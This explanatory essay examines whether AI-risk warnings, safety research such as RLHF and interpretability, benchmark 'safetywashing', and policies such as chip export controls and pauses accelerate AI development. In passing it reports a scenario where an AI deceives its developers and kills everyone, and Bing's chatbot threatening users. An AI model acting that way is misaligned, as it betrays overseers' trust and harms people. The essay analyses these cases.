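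Bostrom drew a lesson from military research that also applies to AI. If secrets leak faster as a leader pulls further ahead, racing may not widen the lead and may only bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. American policy has seldom followed this advice for AI. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for lighter regulation and faster approval of data centers. The government might have wanted those things for economic reasons anyway, but presenting AI as a race made them easier to defend.

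### Two influential forecasts

The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) combined all three claims: that AI is powerful, that it is dangerous, and that a rival is about to get it. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company fired him. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He warned that the companies could neither control superintelligence nor protect its secrets from spies, and concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the government to eventually take over the project, much as it had with the atomic bomb.

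The essay's clearest effect was financial. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name, and by the summer of 2025 it managed over $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The fund bet on chips, power and other things that AI growth requires. Buying existing shares in a chip maker doesn't directly pay for a new factory, but it can raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money for one. The fund's direct effect on the pace of AI is probably slight compared with that of the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies were spending on data centers. The essay may also have influenced much richer readers, but that is harder to trace.

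Its effect on government is even less clear. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-like program to develop AGI its top recommendation. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar five months earlier. The commission's members could have got the idea from him, from AI companies, or from others in Washington, where comparing AI to the atomic bomb had become common.

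*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, warned against an AI race. The scenario follows an American company and its Chinese rival month by month. In one ending, the leaders keep going despite signs that their AI is deceiving them, and the AI later kills everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to fix it. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance worried that China would not pause as well.

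Vance's answer is a small example of an unwanted response to the story, which was meant to show that racing could be fatal to both countries. But he may well have believed in the rivalry before reading it, and he did not say that it had made him want to go faster. There is evidence that both forecasts influenced what powerful people read and talked about, but none that would let anyone estimate how many days sooner or later AI will arrive because of them.

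### September 2026

By contrast, the public heard directly from Jacob Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS, and wrote in a post that the companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about one million in its first two days.

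Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. The leaders of four frontier companies endorsed a slower pace the same week. Some of this had begun earlier. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

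Several polls allow a rough comparison of public opinion before and after Coxon resigned. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) covers a survey from May, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers one that ended in early June. YouGov had also asked about technology and human extinction before the resignation, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) came out three weeks afterward. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey that the Associated Press and the research center NORC released in October.

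| Question | Before the resignation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | 71% yes (Economist/YouGov) | 64% yes (AP-NORC) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Close to the later figure (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% more harm (Quinnipiac, September) |
| Could it end humanity? | 41% concerned that some technology will (YouGov); 27% thought extinction from AI likely (Jain) | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) |

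The large rise in the last row is unreliable because the pollsters asked different questions. It is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten survival than to call extinction likely. The fall from 71% to 64% in the first row is no more reliable, since the two pollsters may have offered different answer choices. Only Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the event, and its result hardly changed.

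Public opinion of AI had begun to sour earlier, often for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before, Semafor reported. Lichtenberg points to the spread of data centers and the fear of higher electricity bills. Surveys had shown most people turning against data centers around February and March. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter, which is a more concrete slowdown than any resignation has produced.

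So Coxon's post seems to have raised attention far more than it changed opinions. That could still be important, because people who already hold a view may start to act on it once they see politicians and company leaders taking it seriously. In the survey that Jain presents, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues, and only 6% of all voters ranked it that high.

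Polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want AI development to slow down. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% said they should slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans favored slowing AI but not stopping it. The race argument has been very effective with presidents but seems to persuade voters less. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

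All this may not slow AI. President Trump resisted a slowdown, citing China, as Ortutay and Sanders note. The attention also didn't quickly bring campaigners money. In November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still very short of funds and that few people were using what was probably a brief chance to slow AI down. Gates founded one such group and so has an interest in saying this. Still, investors had ways to turn attention to AI into action long before campaigners did.

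### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think the companies like these warnings because a product that might end the world sounds valuable. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarizes the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their own valuations, and invite rules that only large established companies could afford to follow.

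Axios replies that its reporters spoke with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them more and more frightened. These people can see models the public cannot, so it would be reckless to ignore them. Coxon's case is harder to explain as salesmanship. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price.

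The reply is convincing about Coxon's sincerity, but much less so about the sincerity of colleagues who backed him while still working there. Even so, a sincere warning can attract investors just as well as a cynical one, since an attention hazard doesn't require bad faith. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they seem to have done more to convince the public of the danger than to build trust in the people in charge. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

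The number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Both true and false claims can spread this way.

### Which messages speed things up?

"AI is dangerous", "AI is powerful" and "our rivals will get it first" usually appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the evidence that they sped up AI development is strongest for the claim about rivals. OpenAI's founders gave it in their emails as the reason to create the company, frontier companies use it to help justify continuing, and Trump used it in 2026 to refuse a slowdown. People can use it against any proposal for caution, including one that would otherwise have succeeded.

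The claim that AI is powerful has surely attracted money and talent, but warnings are now a minor source of that claim. Bostrom noted in his work on idea hazards that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to copy it. ChatGPT was such a demonstration, and Google and investors learned more about the commercial value of language models from its success than from a decade of essays about extinction. A new essay on AI's dangers might have introduced them to the subject in 2010, but today it would add very little to what they know of AI's power.

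There is little evidence that warnings about AI's dangers speed up its development when they don't include an appeal to beat someone else. Such warnings did interest Musk and Altman in the problem, which was necessary but not sufficient for the founding of OpenAI. In 2026 the warnings reached voters who couldn't start an AI laboratory, many of whom already disliked data centers, and the visible response was a demand for rules. The effect of a warning may depend as much on its audience as on its wording, because a billionaire who becomes afraid of AI can found a company, while most other people can only ask somebody to slow down.

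## Does safety research make AI more capable?

A model that does what people ask is safer in one sense, because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. It is also more useful, so its maker can charge more for it and raise more money to train the next one. Making a model more obedient for the sake of safety may therefore also speed up AI. Greater capability, in turn, can make a model safer or more dangerous. For example, a model that knows enough chemistry to tutor a student can also help a poisoner. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-2, which writes worse and knows less but cannot help anyone design a weapon.

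Safety research can speed AI up without giving a model any new ability. It may make existing abilities easier to use, or remove a fault that had kept a product off the market. Either change brings in money, so test scores alone can't show how much the research speeds AI up.

### Training on human feedback

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Language models needed something similar because pretraining, their first stage of training, only teaches them to predict the next word of text from the internet. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments, which is a reasonable guess at how a web page with that request might continue.

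Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, for 33,000 requests. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer.
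3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The first and third steps of the tuning together used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

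InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and because it was better at following instructions, including bad ones, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when someone asked for toxic text.

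According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out. On this account, RLHF barely made the model more capable. But it made the model easier to sell, and by January 2022 OpenAI had made the tuned models the default for developers using its service. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

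### How much did it speed things up?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were racing to compete. If RLHF made that success possible, a safety technique helped start the most intense competition AI had seen.

In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, made what he called wild guesses about how much he had accelerated AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate it, but not among the top ten. He also thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

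Christiano thought the effect was small. In his view, other companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also doubted that keeping AI bad at doing what people want would help, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then rush to invest when they noticed what the models could do. He compared that approach to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. He also saw a benefit in RLHF, because he believed researchers needed a working basic method before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose answers people can't check.

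One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought the chat format and free public access mattered more, because few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were. The critic guessed that total investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and more companies had joined the race. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, or at least four to eight weeks.

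There is some evidence on whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on the contractors' written answers in about 73% of comparisons, so the training steps after imitation clearly helped. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023 and apparently had not gone through RLHF. But others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

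It is harder to say how soon a rival would have developed RLHF independently. DeepMind had used it in a chatbot called Sparrow by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, which suggests OpenAI's lead was short. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow is poor evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI's team.

The estimates for RLHF therefore run from a few days to a couple of months. Even the higher figure refers to time lost in 2022 or earlier, when researchers had only weak models to study. Christiano similarly argued that an extra week in 2018 would have achieved little, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk. He also thought the stronger case against people like him was that they had helped train large language models at all.

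### A test for side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave the problem its usual name, capabilities externalities, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They were thinking particularly of training on human preferences. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy preferences across many tasks partly trains it to be smarter. Truthfulness raises the same problem, because a model can become more truthful either by knowing more facts, which makes it more capable, or by becoming more honest about what it already knows.

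In their test, researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety property, such as resistance to attack, and then measure its effect on general capabilities, such as accuracy on a standard benchmark. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. The most cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capabilities almost unchanged.

Suppose that among ordinary models, every 10 points of capability come with 5 points of safety. A new method that adds 10 points of capability and 6 of safety improves safety by only 1 point more than ordinary progress would. Another method that adds 4 points of safety and no capability ranks lower on a safety leaderboard, but its safety gain beyond ordinary progress is four times as large.

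Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the example of anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the model's training data. More accurate image-recognition models are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, including Hendrycks, applies both steps to its own method, which makes a model "unlearn" knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In a small model called Zephyr, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58% to 57%. The method passes easily because the model became safer and very slightly less capable. But the test doesn't show how long a gain in safety will last. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the missing knowledge by training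 a model treated this way on ten unrelated examples.

The result can also depend on what counts as a capability. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. RLHF then produced safety with almost no capabilities externality as measured by those tests, but OpenAI's customers preferred its effect to that of making the model 100 times larger. Tests that don't measure usefulness to customers can miss the effect that matters most for investment.

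Some researchers object that they need stronger models to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build those models anyway, and that many important problems can be studied now. This is sensible advice for a university group, but less helpful to someone at a frontier AI company, whose own colleagues are building the stronger models.

### The safetywashing study

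The test applies to one method at a time. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a company can train a larger model, get a higher score and announce that it has advanced safety. "Safetywashing" is their name for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

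They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score, based on 12 tests of things such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled every test to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of test results along which the models differ most:

capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

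Here each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. They then repeated the calculation using the computing power used to train each model instead of its capabilities score. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

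| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recognizing everyday right and wrong (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
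| Winning users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 | −0.67 |
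| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and a benchmark's topic did not reliably predict whether its scores would. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave better in the text games. People use "adversarial robustness" for both solving language puzzles written to trick older models and resisting jailbreaks, but puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while jailbreak resistance had a negative correlation.

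Even the formula for a calibration score can affect how closely it tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is right. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 60% gets 0.24 on that second term, and one whose confidence is always 90% gets 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model gets a better score only because it is right more often.

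These correlations are good evidence that capability raises many safety scores, but much weaker evidence that safety research raises capability, because Ren and colleagues compared finished models and did not trace what any research project had contributed. A researcher whose success depends on a score like TruthfulQA has a reason to make the model smarter, but can also improve the score in other ways. The criticism is least fair to work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Researchers in that area use difficult tests such as GPQA to see whether a less knowledgeable judge can reach the right answer with help, rather than how well the model does alone.

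### What newer studies change

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but its main finding has held up. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were reliable enough to analyze. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks for the same topic. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

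One example is the bias test BBQ. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy scores on BBQ resembled scores on reasoning tests more than scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model. Refusing harmful requests was an exception to the general pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but general ability explained little of either kind of refusal.

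Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, often resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same topic did. This is a reason to read the older correlations cautiously, because most of the tests behind the 2024 capabilities score were multiple choice, and so were several of the safety benchmarks that correlated with it most strongly. Part of what looked like general capability may have been skill at multiple-choice tests. That skill can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench uses open conversation and still had a correlation of 0.79.

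Many models now work as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and the evidence on agents is more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. The benchmark's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score also has a more basic flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models scored.

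Their study also shows how unreliable small samples are. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when only nine models were included. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, many from the same few families, so their moderate correlations could easily be off by a fair amount.

Some safety gains don't come from capability alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from greater capability alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to demonstrate this sort of improvement.

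### Has interpretability made AI more efficient?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Some people worry that it could also make AI more capable, because people who understand a machine can usually improve it. Ren and colleagues left this area out because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

In the best-documented case, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads" in 2022. An induction head is a small mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

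People designing alternatives to the transformer found this useful. Transformers rely on attention, which compares every word with the words before it and so takes a lot of computation for long texts. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a simple induction task, among others, to find out why designs that needed less computation were worse at language. Those designs were bad at recalling earlier words, so the team built one that was better at it. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Michael Poli and colleagues used similar recall tasks, and their model matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute. Work on Mamba, a well-known design from later that year, also used an induction task.

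A 20% saving is real but not large. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, ordinary progress would produce a 20% saving in less than three months. The true effect of interpretability must be much smaller than that. Hyena showed its saving in small models, and most leading developers kept using attention. The new designs also grew out of a separate line of mathematical work, and other researchers had been using recall tasks since at least 2016. Research on induction heads helped the designers diagnose a problem they might well have found anyway.

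Interpretability research has so far produced a traceable gain in AI capabilities, but it probably sped up progress by days or weeks at most. That was when researchers could explain only small parts of a model. If they learn to explain why a large model fails at a difficult task, companies will want to use the explanation to fix the model, and the speedup could become much larger.

### Keeping results private

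Some researchers have responded to the worry by withholding results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default, publishing only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI hoped to understand the foundations of AI much better, and feared that any real breakthrough would also help people build dangerous systems. It also wanted its staff to be able to think without first asking whether an idea was safe to share.

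The secrecy policy had obvious drawbacks. Researchers elsewhere could not correct MIRI's mistakes or build on its work, and donors had to fund research they couldn't see. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the main research effort that had prompted the policy had largely failed and that its leaders had lost hope in it. Outsiders still can't judge whether secrecy contributed to the failure, or whether it kept anything dangerous from spreading. If the work produced no breakthrough, keeping it secret probably prevented very little acceleration of AI.

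Withholding a result delays rivals only until they find it themselves. If that would take them six months, other safety researchers also wait up to six months for it. That delay is worth accepting for a trick that makes training cheaper, but not for a method of detecting deception. Anthropic has roughly followed this division. It said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, and it continued to publish safety research. The same year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a similar rule for interpretability, under which researchers would publish most work widely but first show the results most likely to advance capabilities to a few people they trusted.

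Caution can also keep people from doing useful work. Christiano warned that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they would gain little engineering experience and would struggle to put their ideas into practice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, has said that parts of the field were too careful to avoid such side effects. The evidence mostly supports him. RLHF is the field's largest known spillover, and even its critic estimates that it sped up AI by only a couple of months. Researchers who gave up promising safety work to avoid a far smaller effect probably made a bad trade.

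### Which kinds of work carry the most risk

The side effect is greatest when a method gives developers a better way to tell a model which answers are good. RLHF did this for everyday requests. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, did it for mathematics by training a reward model to check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI presented this partly as alignment research, because it rewards reasoning that people can follow. When the reward model picked the best of many attempted solutions, 78% of its choices were correct, compared with 72% for a reward model that judged only final answers. Scalable oversight could have the same effect on a larger scale, since a way to judge work that experts can't check can also be used to train models to do that work. Research on making agents more reliable also has this side effect, because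 unreliability is a large part of why companies don't give agents more to do.

Among kinds of safety research, interpretability poses a middling risk of making AI more capable. Its effect has been small so far, and its future effect is uncertain. Work on honesty and calibration is probably less risky, provided that researchers measure these qualities in a way that doesn't reward a model simply for knowing more.

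Safety research improves capabilities least when it limits what a model will do or helps people notice when something is wrong. Examples include work on resistance to jailbreaks, unlearning, tests for dangerous abilities and systems that monitor agents for misbehavior. None of these makes a model better at mathematics or programming, and some make it slightly worse. They can still speed up a release if a company was waiting for better safeguards, an effect that no benchmark would measure. Someone choosing among these topics therefore needs to know whether the company would release the model even if the research failed. If it would, the research brings the release forward little or not at all. If it would wait, the research shortens the wait, and whether that is harmful depends on how well the safeguards work.

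## Can policies meant to reduce AI risk backfire by speeding it up?

A policy can hold back what it targets and still bring powerful AI sooner. If a government limits chips, developers may find methods that need fewer. If a careful company pauses, a careless one may take its customers and its lead. Officials who hear that AI will decide their country's future may conclude that the country should build it faster.

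### Chip controls and the ways around them

American controls on chip exports to China are the best-studied limit on an input to AI. Their official purpose is national security, but some people who worry about AI support them because a longer American lead would leave more room to slow down. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2022 it restricted exports of AI chips to China, and later tightened the rules. Chinese companies bought weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply, and smuggled others.

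US export controls seriously damaged Chinese chipmaking. Without them, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first advanced chipmaking machine in 2019 and might have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The American commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, about a fifth of what China had legally imported from Nvidia the year before. The shortage seems to have limited how many people can use Chinese models more than how good the models are. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

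The controls sped up Chinese AI overall only if they led to extra efficiency gains large enough to outweigh the missing chips. Suppose a developer has a quarter of the chips it would have had without the controls. Efficiency normally improves about threefold a year, or ninefold in two years. To be as far along after two years as it would have been without the controls, the developer would need four times that, a 36-fold improvement, or sixfold a year.

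Inventing efficient methods often doesn't take many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power their inventors used. By these estimates, developers could have invented about half of the methods with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the inventors used more computing power than the estimates show. But they could probably have managed with less if chips had been scarce.

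Getting the full benefit of a method can take far more chips than inventing it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's computing power to reach a modest level of quality, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller improvements they tested helped equally at every size. All their models were tiny, so their conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

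Together, these two studies suggest how the controls could speed up AI worldwide while holding China back. Chinese researchers can invent efficient methods with few chips, and their companies often publish the results. American companies can then use those methods with many more chips, and in some cases gain more from them. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may also end up in American data centers. Both effects are plausible, but the studies don't measure either one.

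There is some evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted toward saving computing power after October 2022. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and 0.012 per American one, a difference of about one copy per project every eight weeks. The timing suggests a link, but both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the chip controls escalated. Kyle Chan noted in testimony to a House committee that Chinese laboratories are also short of capital, which would push them to economize even if they could buy any chip.

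#### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long ago American models reached the scores that Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied the same method to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. Stanford University's annual AI report, which Business Today (2026) summarizes, instead compares the best models' scores at one time and calls the gap "effectively closed".

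| Measure | When | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Epoch's index, estimated for Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis' index, for Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Top score, in Stanford's report (Business Today) | March 2026 | 2.7% |

The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to short programming jobs and agent tasks, which Kimi K3 is especially good at. American companies were also holding back some of their strongest models, so all these figures may understate the gap.

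The gap might have been even narrower without the controls, so a narrow gap doesn't show that they backfired. China had other ways to catch up. Nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had studied or trained in China, according to a Hoover Institution report that Fortune (2026) describes. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Catching up is also easier when the leader has already shown which approaches work.

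The effect on China's chip industry may last longer. China was already trying to make its own chips, but the controls "clearly accelerated" the effort, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The controls also damaged SMIC, so China is trying harder but with worse tools. By July 2026, domestic AI chips had passed half of the Chinese market, though Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Market share overstates China's progress because the domestic share rises whenever Nvidia loses a sale, even if Huawei makes no more chips.

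Lifting an export control may not undo its effects. By the time President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). This could matter for safety later because the United States cannot build monitoring devices into chips that China makes for itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the possible drawbacks of export controls.

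The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, mostly by restricting how widely companies can offer it. It is much less clear whether the controls have delayed powerful AI at all, because they don't slow American companies, which were already ahead.

### Who carries on when someone pauses?

Hassabis objected to the March 2023 open letter not only because he feared a compute overhang, but also because he thought only the people who signed it would have stopped. He told his biographer that a useful pause would have had to include the whole world, and asked who would have monitored it. But the letter had called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange one quickly. So Hassabis was objecting to the partial pause he thought the letter would produce. No leading company paused, so the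 effects of a partial pause weren't tested. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

When the leading AI company pauses alone, the frontier stands still until that company resumes or its nearest rival catches up, whichever comes first. If a company that is four months ahead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks. If it pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by four months, and the rival leads for the other eight. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 lasted weeks, probably too little time for anyone to overtake them.

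If all American companies stopped, *L* would be the time China needs to match the best existing American model. This is longer than the past gaps shown in the table. Based on trends in July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, about 11 months after its release. China might also slow down once it had caught up, because it would have no stronger American model to copy. A national pause of several months therefore carries less risk of displacement than people often assume, but a pause of several years would carry a lot of risk.

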